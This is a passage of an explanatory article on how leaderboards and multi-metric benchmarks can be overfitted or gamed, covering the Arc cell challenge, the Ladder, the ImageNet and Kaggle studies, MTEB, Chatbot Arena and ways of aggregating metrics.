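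The jac column points to a remaining weakness. This metric is the number of genes on both the true and predicted lists divided by the number on either. According to DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, Arc found that silencing a gene typically changed 22 to 44 others, but Illumina's model predicted about 500 on the leaderboard's cell lines. With 44 true genes and 500 predicted ones, jac cannot exceed 0.09 before scaling, even if the model finds all 44.

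After the first contest, Arc wrote that biologists often consider the list of changed genes the most relevant result of such an experiment. A biologist who used Illumina's list to choose genes for further study would follow many false leads. But jac is only one of six metrics, so high scores on PDS and mse easily compensated for a jac score near zero.

DeepTech also reports that the ten best models on the leaderboard predicted responses that were too similar across cell types. Silencing the same gene in two cell lines produces real effects with a similarity of about 0.55, but the predicted effects had similarities of 0.77 to 0.89. The task was meant to test this difference between cell types, yet none of the six metrics measures it directly. A model can get much of the available score by transferring the effects that cell types share.

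Technical choices can also cause small differences in rank. Arc found that two ways of generating individual cells from the same average prediction could differ by 0.004 in aggregate score, about twice the gap between third and fourth place.

Better metrics for telling perturbations apart may still be possible. *Score Distributions, Not Cells* (2026) proposes an alternative to PDS called CDS, which compares whole populations of cells. On real cells from the challenge, CDS identified the silenced gene more reliably than PDS, but it can identify only genes in its training set. Because the test used measured rather than predicted cells, it doesn't show how CDS would have ranked the contest's entries or how easily a developer could exploit the metric.

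## Machine-learning leaderboards: how much overfitting repeated testing causes

Arc kept its final test genes hidden because teams could watch the live leaderboard and adjust their models to it. Machine-learning researchers have studied this problem longer than biologists have. In theory, repeated testing can quickly cause severe overfitting to a test set, but studies of real competitions have found much less.

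### Fixed and adaptive submissions

Suppose a test set has n items and a submission's score is the share it answers correctly. The score is an estimate of the submission's true accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar items. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start with k submissions that developers fixed before seeing any score. The probability that at least one of the k scores is wrong by more than ε is at most

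2k × exp(−2ε²n)

Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln(40k) / 2n)

With 4,000 items, ε is 2.1 percentage points for one submission, 3.6 for a thousand and 4.7 for a million. Because k appears only inside a logarithm, one test set could be used for a very large number of fixed submissions.

The formula no longer holds when developers use earlier scores to make later submissions, because those submissions then depend on the test items. Blum and Hardt demonstrate this with an attack on yes/no questions that requires no knowledge of the subject:

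1. Submit k lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

With 4,000 questions, the kept lists are right only about 0.6 percentage points more often than chance, but the majority vote combines these small advantages. For moderate k, the vote's gain over 50% grows as √(k/n), not √(ln k / n). The table gives the expected scores, calculated with a normal approximation.

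| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% |
| 10,000 | 53.0% | 81.4% |

On any other questions, the majority vote would be right about half the time. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a competition with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the public leaderboard. The attacker didn't need to know which 4,000. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, rounded its scores to five decimal places at the time, which gave no protection against the attack.

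### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, limits what developers learn from each submission. The leaderboard shows a new error rate, rounded, only if it is lower than the best so far by more than a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best. For example, if the margin is one percentage point and the best error rate is 20%, the leaderboard shows 20% for a submission that scores 19.5% and 19% for one that scores 18.7%.

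With that margin, the reported error can improve at most about 100 times, however many submissions a developer makes. This limits how many different sequences of replies the developer could receive. Each sequence leads to a particular series of submissions, so the formula for fixed submissions can cover all possible series at once. With a suitable margin, the leaderboard's error is at most of the order of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), which again grows only slowly with k. No leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of √(ln k / n).

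A practical version sets the margin automatically, based on how much the errors of two submissions differ from item to item. This version showed only a small bias under attack, because random lists seldom beat the previous best by the margin and the attacker therefore learned about only a few good ones.

The Ladder has weaknesses. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that if a participant holds several accounts, the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reported a vulnerability that causes severe overfitting when the test set is small. The Ladder also gives the same reply to a slightly worse submission and a much worse one, so developers lose useful information.

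Blum and Hardt then applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The rankings hardly changed, because there had been little overfitting to prevent. The leading submissions even tended to have slightly higher errors on the public part of the test set than on the private part.

Blum and Hardt suggest that overfitting is often mild because developers who check only whether a new version clearly beats their best one are in effect already using the Ladder. This is less reassuring for automated searches such as ERA, which uses every score and rewards even tiny gains.

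### The ImageNet and Kaggle studies

Two 2019 studies measured how much overfitting had occurred in practice. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two collections of labelled images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Researchers had competed on both for almost a decade, often tuning their models directly on the test images. The new sets had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. The images came from the same sources as the originals, and labellers received the original instructions.

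Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed.

| Test | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | None |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | None |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | From 1st to 3rd |
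| ImageNet | AlexNet, an early neural network | 56.5% | 44.0% | None |

On CIFAR-10, the best model lost 2.9 points and the older method lost 12.5. If years of tuning had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, since their developers could build on what earlier researchers had learned from the same test images.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. They tested this on ImageNet by making three versions of the new test set that differed in how consistently labellers had matched images to their classes. Average accuracy fell by 11.8 points on one version and by 3.2 on another, and rose by 2.1 on the third. All three contained correctly labelled images from the same source, so a small change in image selection can account for the whole drop.

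Recht and colleagues also argued that newer models had become more robust, because each point gained on the original CIFAR-10 test corresponded to 1.7 points on the new one. Part of this effect comes from measuring in percentages, since a model that makes few errors has fewer borderline images to get wrong. Converting each accuracy to a position on a bell curve, as they also do, corrects for this. On this scale, the seven CIFAR-10 models in their summary table fall by nearly the same amount, between 0.42 and 0.47, with no trend from older to newer, as expected if the new test were simply harder for every model.

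A drop in scores that preserves the models' order is therefore weak evidence of overfitting to the data. But a preserved order does not rule out overfitting, because tuning could have inflated every model's score by about the same amount. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this and say that testing for it would probably require a new test set drawn from exactly the same pool as the old one.

Kaggle usually splits each competition's test set at random into a public part, used for the scores shown during the competition, and a private part, used for the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 Kaggle classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

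They found little or no overfitting. Even among the top submissions, it could typically have affected accuracy by less than one percentage point. Most competitions with larger gaps had an unusual test set. In one, the organisers had split brain recordings from seven people by person instead of at random, and another had only 400 public and 100 private examples.

Roelofs and colleagues therefore question whether limiting the reuse of test sets makes results more reliable. Their data cannot show whether it does, because Kaggle restricted how often people could submit and based prizes on the private scores. Competitors thus had less opportunity and less incentive to overfit to the public scores than developers who can test without limit.

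*Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a team in a Kaggle contest on the Higgs boson that adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth.

A change in rank can also be due to chance. In *MS MARCO* (2021), a study of a search-engine benchmark, the best public entry ranked third or fourth on average on private queries, depending on the metric, but there were only 45 private queries and 5,793 public ones. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of 15 years of competitions, found that public and private scores generally moved together, though with considerable variation.

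Neither of the 2019 studies tested overfitting to the metrics. Recht and colleagues reproduced the original labelling process, so a model that had learned the labellers' habits would have kept that advantage on the new images. Roelofs and colleagues compared scores on the same metric. Each competition had only one metric, so a gain on one metric could not offset a loss on another.

### Training on test items and tuning to a score

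In all these competitions, developers learned about the hidden answers only through their scores. Developers of language models, however, may train on the test items themselves, because their huge text collections can include published benchmarks.

Test scores reveal far less information than the answers themselves. A score on 4,000 yes/no questions has 4,001 possible values, so it carries at most 12 bits of information, while the answers contain 4,000. An attacker who submits 1,000 random answer lists and sees only their scores can expect to reach only 61%, whereas a model that has memorised the answers can score 100% on its first attempt.

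Developers can also train a model on the kind of task a benchmark tests without using any of the benchmark's items. For example, they might train it on thousands of exam questions that resemble the benchmark's. Gordienko and colleagues distinguish this practice, called training on the test task, from leaks of test data.

| What the developer uses | Likely result on new items of the same kind | Likely result on other tasks |
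|---|---|---|
| Test items and their answers | The score drops, often sharply. | Little or no gain |
| Similar training data | Most of the gain remains. | A smaller gain, or none |
| Scores of earlier versions | The part of the gain that came from luck disappears. | Depends on what the tuning changed |

New test items are therefore most useful for detecting memorisation, and much less useful for showing that a developer has prepared a model for one narrow kind of test. Even a large drop in score can have several causes, as with the gap between SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

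### From GLUE to current language-model suites

GLUE popularised averaging across many language tasks in 2018, ranking models by their mean score on nine of them. SuperGLUE followed in 2019 with harder tasks. Later suites, including MMLU, BIG-bench and HELM, were much broader. Gordienko and colleagues analysed results for 4,507 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which included BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of 24 difficult tasks.

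Current comparisons often combine whole benchmarks. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, for example, gives fixed weights to selected benchmarks. Other comparisons rely on the results that developers choose to publish. Lin and Lin found scores for only 10.3% of the model-benchmark pairs in their collection. A score may be missing because the benchmark is expensive to run or newer than the model, but developers can also leave out benchmarks on which their model did badly.

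Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, avoided this problem by running 54 benchmarks themselves. They tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, each with two sets of software for using tools and carrying out tasks. A single common factor explained most of the variation in scores. They selected 12 of the benchmarks, and on each of the others the models ranked much as they did on one of those 12, with a correlation of at least 0.7.

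An average of 54 benchmarks therefore contains far fewer than 54 independent measurements. The common factor may be general ability, but it could also include training practices that raise scores on many benchmarks at once. The factor is probably stronger because the models ranged from small, cheap ones to the most capable, and a much better model tends to score higher on every benchmark.

On 13 of the 54 benchmarks, the best models already scored above 90%. These benchmarks hardly separate the leaders, so the ranking depends on unsolved tasks in the others. Many of those tasks are faulty, and reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest candidate tasks as broken. One task in SWE-bench Pro, for instance, required log messages to use wording that the instructions never mentioned, so a correct solution could fail. A developer who raises a score by learning to guess such requirements is overfitting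 to the metrics.

### MTEB and models trained on its tasks

The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) resembles the single-cell benchmarks in subject and design. A text embedding represents a passage as a list of numbers so that a computer can find passages with similar meanings. Search engines use these embeddings to match documents to a query.

*MTEB* (2022) introduced the first version of the benchmark, which had eight types of task with up to 15 datasets each. None of the more than 30 models tested was the best at every task. The current English version has 41 datasets and seven types of task, according to *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026). It reports two means, one over all the datasets and one over the types. The only dataset in a type has a weight of 1/41 in the first mean but 1/7 in the second, almost six times as much. A developer who wants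 to raise the first mean therefore has reason to concentrate on types with many datasets.

Many of the datasets in MTEB, a text-embedding benchmark, come with a training set from the same source as the test set. Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025) report in *Maintaining MTEB* that the highest-ranking models on the older English version got their scores by training on benchmark tasks, and warn that lower-ranked models might do better on unfamiliar data.

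In response, MTEB's maintainers asked developers to disclose their training data and introduced a zero-shot score:

z = 1 − (number of benchmark datasets the model trained on) / (total number of benchmark datasets)

A model trained on data for two of the 41 datasets has a zero-shot score of about 95%. e5-mistral-7b-instruct has this score and still performs well across the benchmark. The score depends only on how many datasets a model trained on, not on how much it trained on each or how closely the training data resembled the test.

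At first, the leaderboard showed only models with a zero-shot score of 100% or with unknown training data. This gave developers a reason not to disclose their training data, because disclosing that a model had trained on even one benchmark dataset would hide it from the leaderboard. After users complained, the maintainers dropped the filter and showed more detailed information about each model's training data.

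Another response was RTEB, a benchmark for document search that combines public and private datasets. InfoQ (2025) reported its launch in October 2025 and explained that models often do well on public benchmarks but worse in real use. According to Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB*, the maintainers run the private tests themselves.

A lower score on the private datasets would not prove overfitting, since those datasets may be harder, as the new ImageNet images were. A much larger drop than competing models show would be stronger evidence. But the leaderboard no longer allows this comparison, because the maintainers had temporarily removed the private column, according to MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual* page in late November 2026. A change to MTEB's code also removed the private datasets from the mean and the ranking, so models are now ranked entirely on data that anyone can train on.

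*The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) measured how far models' scores fall when the texts in MTEB datasets change. On the English datasets, models lost an average of 0.49 points less on those they had trained on than on those they had not. They should have lost more if training on a benchmark's data made them dependent on its exact texts.

This suggests that known training on MTEB data did not cause the drops, but the records do not cover undisclosed training. A model that has become good at a narrow task may also do well on altered versions of it, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would do on other tasks.

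### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

LMArena's leaderboard Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, gets new test items from its users. A user enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them, and one rated 10 points above should win about 51%.

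New prompts make it harder to memorise the test, but Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that companies could test several private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025. Ratings are noisy, so a version chosen because it scored highest will tend to have a rating that is too high.

Estimates of the effect differ widely. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives two different results, a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions and one of about 50 points from 20. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes arrive.

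Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the real leaderboard. They submitted the same model twice under different names, and it got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model got 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. LMArena replied that the ratings of the identical models were within each other's margins of error. That is true, but a company that publishes the higher of two ratings benefits from this kind of error.

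The margins of error, about 20 points either way, suggest that luck has a limited effect. They imply a standard deviation of about 10, so the best of 27 identical versions would get a rating about 20 points too high on average, and this excess would shrink with more votes. A gain of 100 points would require versions that voters really prefer.

A model that Arena's users prefer may not be better for other people, although LMArena says that any substantial gain must come from a better model. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may have overfitted to the formats and subjects that are popular on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues mention a sample of 33,000 Arena conversations that included dozens of questions about Star Trek but none about Chaucer. A company that chooses the version that best suits these users may be overfitting to the metrics, and more votes from the same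 users would only confirm the choice.

Companies can also train on the prompts and votes they receive from Arena. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small language model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They compared each version with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, which uses a language model to judge responses to a fixed set of 500 Arena prompts.

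| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to Arena. LMArena objects that ArenaHard differs from Chatbot Arena because it uses fixed prompts and no human votes. ArenaHard's rankings correlate closely with Arena's, but that correlation might weaken once developers train for it.

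The MMLU results are also weaker evidence than they seem. MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, so practice in answering chat users is unlikely to help much. The versions trained on Arena data may really be better at chat. Testing them on conversations from a different group of users would show whether they are.

Some of the gain could come from repeated prompts. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts they received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. Companies that receive more of the data can therefore prepare better for the following month. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data.

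Both sides have an interest in the dispute. Many of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. Some of their disagreements are mostly about definitions. LMArena disputes a figure of under 9% for open models and gives 40.9% instead, but the paper's figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% it reports for models with downloadable weights brings the total to 38.6%.

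Singh and colleagues recommended that LMArena publish every result and limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. Arena's policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, does neither. Companies may still test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before the test is complete. If they release a model tested this way, Arena marks its rating as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes correct for luck in the private tests, but the company can still pick the version that best suits Arena's users.

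## Other ways of combining metrics and what each one rewards

Arena ranks models on one kind of measurement, users' votes. A benchmark with several metrics has to combine them, and each way of combining them rewards developers for different trade-offs.

The invented example of compensation compared a balanced method, which scores 0.70 on each of four metrics, with a lopsided one, which scores 0.95, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.20. The table shows how the same two methods score under other rules.

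| Rule | Balanced | Lopsided | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.700 | 0.725 | Lopsided |
| Geometric mean | 0.700 | 0.616 | Balanced |
| Minimum | 0.70 | 0.20 | Balanced |
| Average rank (lower is better) | 1.75 | 1.25 | Lopsided |
| Metrics at 0.60 or above | 4 | 3 | Balanced |
| Metrics at 0.75 or above | 0 | 3 | Lopsided |
| Pareto front | On it | On it | Neither |

The geometric mean multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root. The Pareto front is the set of methods that no other method beats on every metric. Both methods are on it, since each beats the other on at least one metric.

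### How developers can exploit each rule

Under the geometric mean, equal percentage gains have equal value, so raising a metric from 0.20 to 0.22 helps as much as raising another from 0.70 to 0.77. This steers developers towards their weakest metric, but high scores on some metrics can still make up for a low score on another. The lopsided method overtakes the balanced one once its fourth metric reaches 0.34. The geometric mean is also very sensitive to scores near zero. Going from 0.01 to 0.02 on one of four metrics raises it by 19%, even if the change is only noise. A single zero makes the overall score zero, so a benchmark that counts missing results as 0, as Open Problems does, could not sensibly use this rule.

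Taking the minimum prevents a high score on one metric from making up for a low score on another, but every other metric can fall to the level of the lowest one without changing the result. A method with scores of 0.70, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95 only ties with the balanced method. The ranking also depends heavily on whichever metric usually has the lowest values. In the fetal lung results, neither Islander nor any of the 13 baselines scored above 0.165 on iLISI, so none could have had a minimum above 0.165, whatever it scored on the other 11 metrics.

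The minimum is more useful when all the metrics are meant to measure the same quality. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares ways of training a language model against several reward models. If the reward is the average of their scores, one reward model that overrates an answer can be enough to mislead the training. If the reward is the lowest score, an answer is over-rewarded only when every reward model overrates it.

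The same paper considers subtracting a multiple of the variance between the scores from their average. With a multiple of 1, the lopsided method drops to 0.63 and loses. But with a large multiple, making a method worse can raise its combined score. With a multiple of 3, lowering one of the lopsided method's scores from 0.95 to 0.90 raises its combined score from 0.438 to 0.441, because its four scores are then closer together.

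Ranking methods by how many metrics pass a threshold gives developers no reason to improve a metric that already passes, or one that they cannot raise enough to pass. In the table, raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.75 changes the winner. Organisers can instead require a minimum score on every metric and rank the qualifying methods by their mean. This limits how far any metric can fall, but developers can still accept a lower score on one metric to gain on another, as long as both stay above the minimum.

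Ranks ignore the size of a lead, so 0.001 counts as much as 0.50. A developer gains most by edging past close competitors, and a metric on which the method is already last can get worse at no cost. Ranks also depend on who else enters. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, give an example with three models and nine tasks, in which a model earns a win each time it beats another model on a task:

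| Tasks | Order of the three models | Order after model 4 enters |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 5–7 | 2, 3, 1 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 8–9 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

Models 1 and 2 start with 10 wins each. After model 4 is added, model 2 leads 19 to 16, although the order of the first three models has not changed on any task. Model 4 loses to model 2 on all nine tasks, so model 2's developer could have broken the tie by submitting a slightly worse version of the same model.

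A method is on the Pareto front if it is the best on any one metric. Even a method that puts every cell at the same point is on the front if no other method mixes the batches as well. The front also becomes less selective as metrics are added. If 16 methods had independent scores, about 3.4 of them would be on the front on average with two metrics, and practically all 16 would be with 13 metrics.

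### What a Pareto front reveals about the test set

Publishing a Pareto front can also make overfitting to the data easier. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked copies of four language-model benchmarks with "routers", programs that send each question to one of two models at random. They submitted 2,048 routers to one benchmark and 32,768 to each of the others. They then combined the promising ones by majority vote, much as Blum and Hardt did with random answers.

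They compared two leaderboards. One showed a router's average score only if that score set a new record. The other showed a router's score on every task unless an earlier submission had scored at least as well on all tasks and better on at least one. A false winner is a final router that comes first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones.

| Benchmark | False winners, records only | False winners, Pareto front |
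|---|---|---|
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61.2% | 100% |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |

No final router came first on the held-out questions in any trial. The front reveals more because a router can join it through luck on a single task, while new records for one average soon become rare.

Allouah and Duchi also prove that this gets worse as the number of metrics grows. Suppose developers make k submissions and users may weight the metrics as they like. With a fixed number of metrics, keeping the best scores accurate only requires the test set to grow in proportion to log k. Once the number of metrics is around log k, the test set must grow in proportion to √k, as it would if the leaderboard reported every score.

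As a remedy, Allouah and Duchi extend the Ladder to several metrics by adding a result to the front only if it is clearly better than earlier ones under some weighting. In the experiment on HELM Capabilities, requiring a lead of half a percentage point reduced false winners to 66.8% with the front and to 8.4% with a single score. The false winners came from deliberate attacks, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

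### Metrics as voters

Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's preferences into a group decision. Applied to benchmarks, it treats each metric as a voter who ranks the methods. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022), for example, offers eight voting procedures as alternatives to the mean.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every such procedure has a weakness. With at least three candidates and two voters, no procedure can meet all of these conditions:

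- It produces a consistent overall ranking from any combination of individual rankings.
- If every voter ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the voters order those two.
- No single voter always decides the result.

Average ranks violate the third condition, as model 4 showed. Majority voting, in which A beats B if more metrics favour A, violates the first. Gordienko and colleagues give an example in *Beyond Arrow* from MMLU's formal logic questions. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and brevity. Each model loses to another, so there is no winner. *Beyond Arrow* reports such cycles in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

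Arrow's theorem applies to procedures that use only rankings. A weighted mean of scores on fixed scales avoids it by using the size of each difference, but someone then has to decide how many points of ARI a point of kBET is worth. A sensible ranking is therefore still possible. Organisers can set these weights, let other entrants affect the order of two methods, or accept that some sets of metrics produce no consistent ranking.

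### When majority voting works

Majority voting doesn't produce cycles if the metrics' rankings are similar enough. Gordienko and colleagues examine three conditions, each of which guarantees that majority voting gives a consistent ranking and meets Arrow's other requirements. The first two also require an odd number of metrics.

- **Single-peaked:** One can arrange the models in a line, for instance by size, so that each metric has a favourite and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction.
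- **Group-separable:** One can divide any set of three or more models into two groups so that each metric places one group entirely above the other.
- **Distance-restricted:** No two metrics disagree about the order of more than one pair of models.

They tested these conditions on Stanford's HELM version of MMLU in 6,972 settings, covering 83 sets of models, 42 combinations of three to six metrics and two tie-breaking rules. Under one tie-breaking rule, at least one condition held for all 57 subjects in 46.5% of settings. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking for an individual subject 93.65% of the time, compared with 66.64% for random rankings.

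The results depend strongly on the choice of metrics. The table covers combinations of three.

| Metrics | Single-peaked | Consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 39.79% | 80.84% |

The four accuracy metrics in the study differ only in how much extra text or variation in format they allow, so they nearly always agree. Voting therefore works best when the metrics already agree, which is when it is least needed. Larger sets of models also met the conditions less often, and 60 of the 83 sets had only three to five models. An integration benchmark with dozens of entries and two conflicting groups of metrics would probably do worse.

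The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In OpenML, a collection of general machine-learning datasets, only four of 80 datasets met one of them, but majority voting still gave a consistent ranking on 40 and a clear winner on another 21. If there is no winner, Gordienko and colleagues suggest shortlisting the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside it, and letting users choose according to their needs.

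Majority voting can also be exploited, because a method needs only a narrow lead on more than half of the metrics to win. In the Islander comparison, a method that led on the ten label-based metrics would win the vote even if it came last on the other two.

### How many datasets a developer must train on

The rules also differ in how many test datasets a developer would have to train on to reach first place. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, by Gordienko and colleagues, gives a short calculation of this number for the mean.

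Suppose a benchmark has m datasets and a model's mean is Δ below the leader's. Training on dataset D raises the model's score there by up to G(D), which adds G(D)/m to its mean. To catch up, the developer needs a set of datasets whose gains satisfy

sum of G(D) ≥ m × Δ

For any given number of datasets, those with the largest gains give the largest sum, so the developer should start with them.

In an invented example, a model scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on five datasets. Its mean is 0.64 and the leader's is 0.80, so it needs total gains of 5 × 0.16 = 0.80 to match the leader. If training produces perfect scores, the two weakest datasets offer gains of 0.6 and 0.5, which are enough to close the gap.

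The table gives the number of datasets that the median model would need under each rule.

| Rule | MMLU, 57 subjects | BIG-Bench Hard, 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 | 13 |
| Median | 23 | 12 |
| Majority voting | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

The mean win rate is the average share of models that a model equals or beats, and it ranks models much as average ranks do. It is the hardest to manipulate because a perfect score on a task counts no more than any other score that ranks first. When scores are averaged, a model that gets 1.00 on a task where the leader has 0.60 makes up for being behind on others. With the win rate, a leader that beats 98% of models on a task is only two points below the maximum, so a rival can gain little on it there and has to catch up on almost every task.

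This advantage mostly applies to models far from the top. Under the mean, only about 44 of the 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard (0.98%) could reach first place by training on five tasks or fewer, compared with about 22 (0.49%) under the win rate. Switching from the mean to the win rate may therefore add little protection when a model is already a strong contender.

Finding the smallest set of datasets under the win rate is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm is fast in every case. This offers little protection either, because standard software found exact answers for both benchmarks. Like ranks, the win rate also depends on which models are compared and reacts to small changes in scores. HELM originally used it, but its 2025 Capabilities benchmark switched to the mean score for these reasons.

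### Weights that discount near-duplicates

Duplicated metrics can distort votes as well as averages. To calculate weights that discount them, Lin and Lin have a language model turn each benchmark's description into a vector. Benchmark i then gets a weight proportional to 1/ρᵢ, where

ρᵢ = Σⱼ exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2h²)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between descriptions i and j, and h determines how close they must be to count as similar. The sum includes the benchmark itself, so an isolated benchmark has ρ = 1. Two identical benchmarks each have ρ = 2 and get half the weight of an isolated one. In the earlier example of a near-copied metric, these weights would restore method P's lead of 0.700 to 0.675.

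Missing scores complicate this. If a model has a score for only one of two copies of a benchmark, the quality they measure gets only half its intended weight. Lin and Lin therefore also test a version that calculates the weights separately for each model, using only the benchmarks for which it has scores. This solved the problem in their controlled tests, but it applies different formulas to different models, as in scIB.

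The descriptions of two metrics don't necessarily show whether they have similar errors. For example, the shape of a cluster can distort both batch silhouette and cell-type silhouette, even though they have opposite purposes. Giving less weight to duplicate metrics also increases the relative weight of unusual ones, including bad ones.

*Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) proves a further limit for a class of weights based on graphs that link similar items. If such weights are designed to resist copies, adding a new item will in some cases increase the weight of an existing one. An organiser who adds a metric may therefore increase another metric's weight by accident.

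### Requiring each cell to pass both tests

Compensation can also occur between cells. Suppose half the cells in an embedding are well mixed across batches and half have neighbours of the right type. If one metric measures batch mixing and another measures cell type, their mean is 0.50 whether or not the two halves are the same cells.

| Embedding | Well mixed | Right cell type | Mean | Both at once |
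|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cells succeed on both | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Different cells succeed on each | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Díaz-Mejía, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Optimizing Organism Wide Single-Cell RNA Alignment Methods*, make this criticism of scIB and propose the K-Neighbors Intersection (KNI) score, which works cell by cell:

1. Find the cell's k nearest neighbours in the embedding.
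2. If too many of them come from the cell's own batch, count the cell as a failure.
3. Otherwise, predict its type as the most common type among the neighbours from other batches.
4. The score is the share of all cells for which the prediction matches the label.

A cell scores nothing if it is well mixed but of the wrong type, or if it is correctly placed but not mixed. Díaz-Mejía and colleagues found that the ability to mix cells was only weakly related to the ability to place them correctly across methods and datasets, so requiring both makes a practical difference.

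On a collection of 11 studies, BA-scVI scored 0.711, ahead of Harmony at 0.646 and a tuned version of scVI at 0.643. On 46 studies, BA-scVI scored 0.632, scVI 0.578 and Harmony 0.488. The same researchers designed both BA-scVI and the score, so these results are weak evidence that BA-scVI is better in general.

The score also counts a cell as a failure if its type occurs in only one batch, because its neighbours should then come from that batch. Díaz-Mejía and colleagues avoided this in the smaller collection by choosing studies that shared their cell types. Good results on some cells can also still offset failures on others, so a method that misplaces every cell of a type that makes up 1% of the data loses only 0.01.

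The definition of a neighbour can matter too. A variant that counts all cells within a fixed distance as neighbours gave most methods similar scores on the smaller collection, but lowered the score for principal component analysis from 0.470 to 0.004.

Díaz-Mejía and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on the labels could defeat KNI, and they recommend KNI only for methods that don't use the labels. Islander would probably score well on it, since most cells in its islands should pass both tests.

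### Why diverse suites give less stable rankings

Adding metrics that measure something different has a drawback. Zhang and Hardt measured how much the rankings of models differ between the tasks in a benchmark, on a scale from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for random ones. They then searched for the largest change they could cause in the overall ranking without changing the order of models on any task.

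For benchmarks that average scores, researchers replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This moves all models' scores on the task closer together, which has the same effect as lowering the task's weight.

| Benchmark | Disagreement between tasks | Pairs of models reversed |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 54% |

Across the benchmarks that average scores, the correlation between disagreement and the share of reversed pairs was 0.96. For 11 benchmarks that use win rates, Zhang and Hardt added weaker models instead of noise and found a correlation of 0.61.

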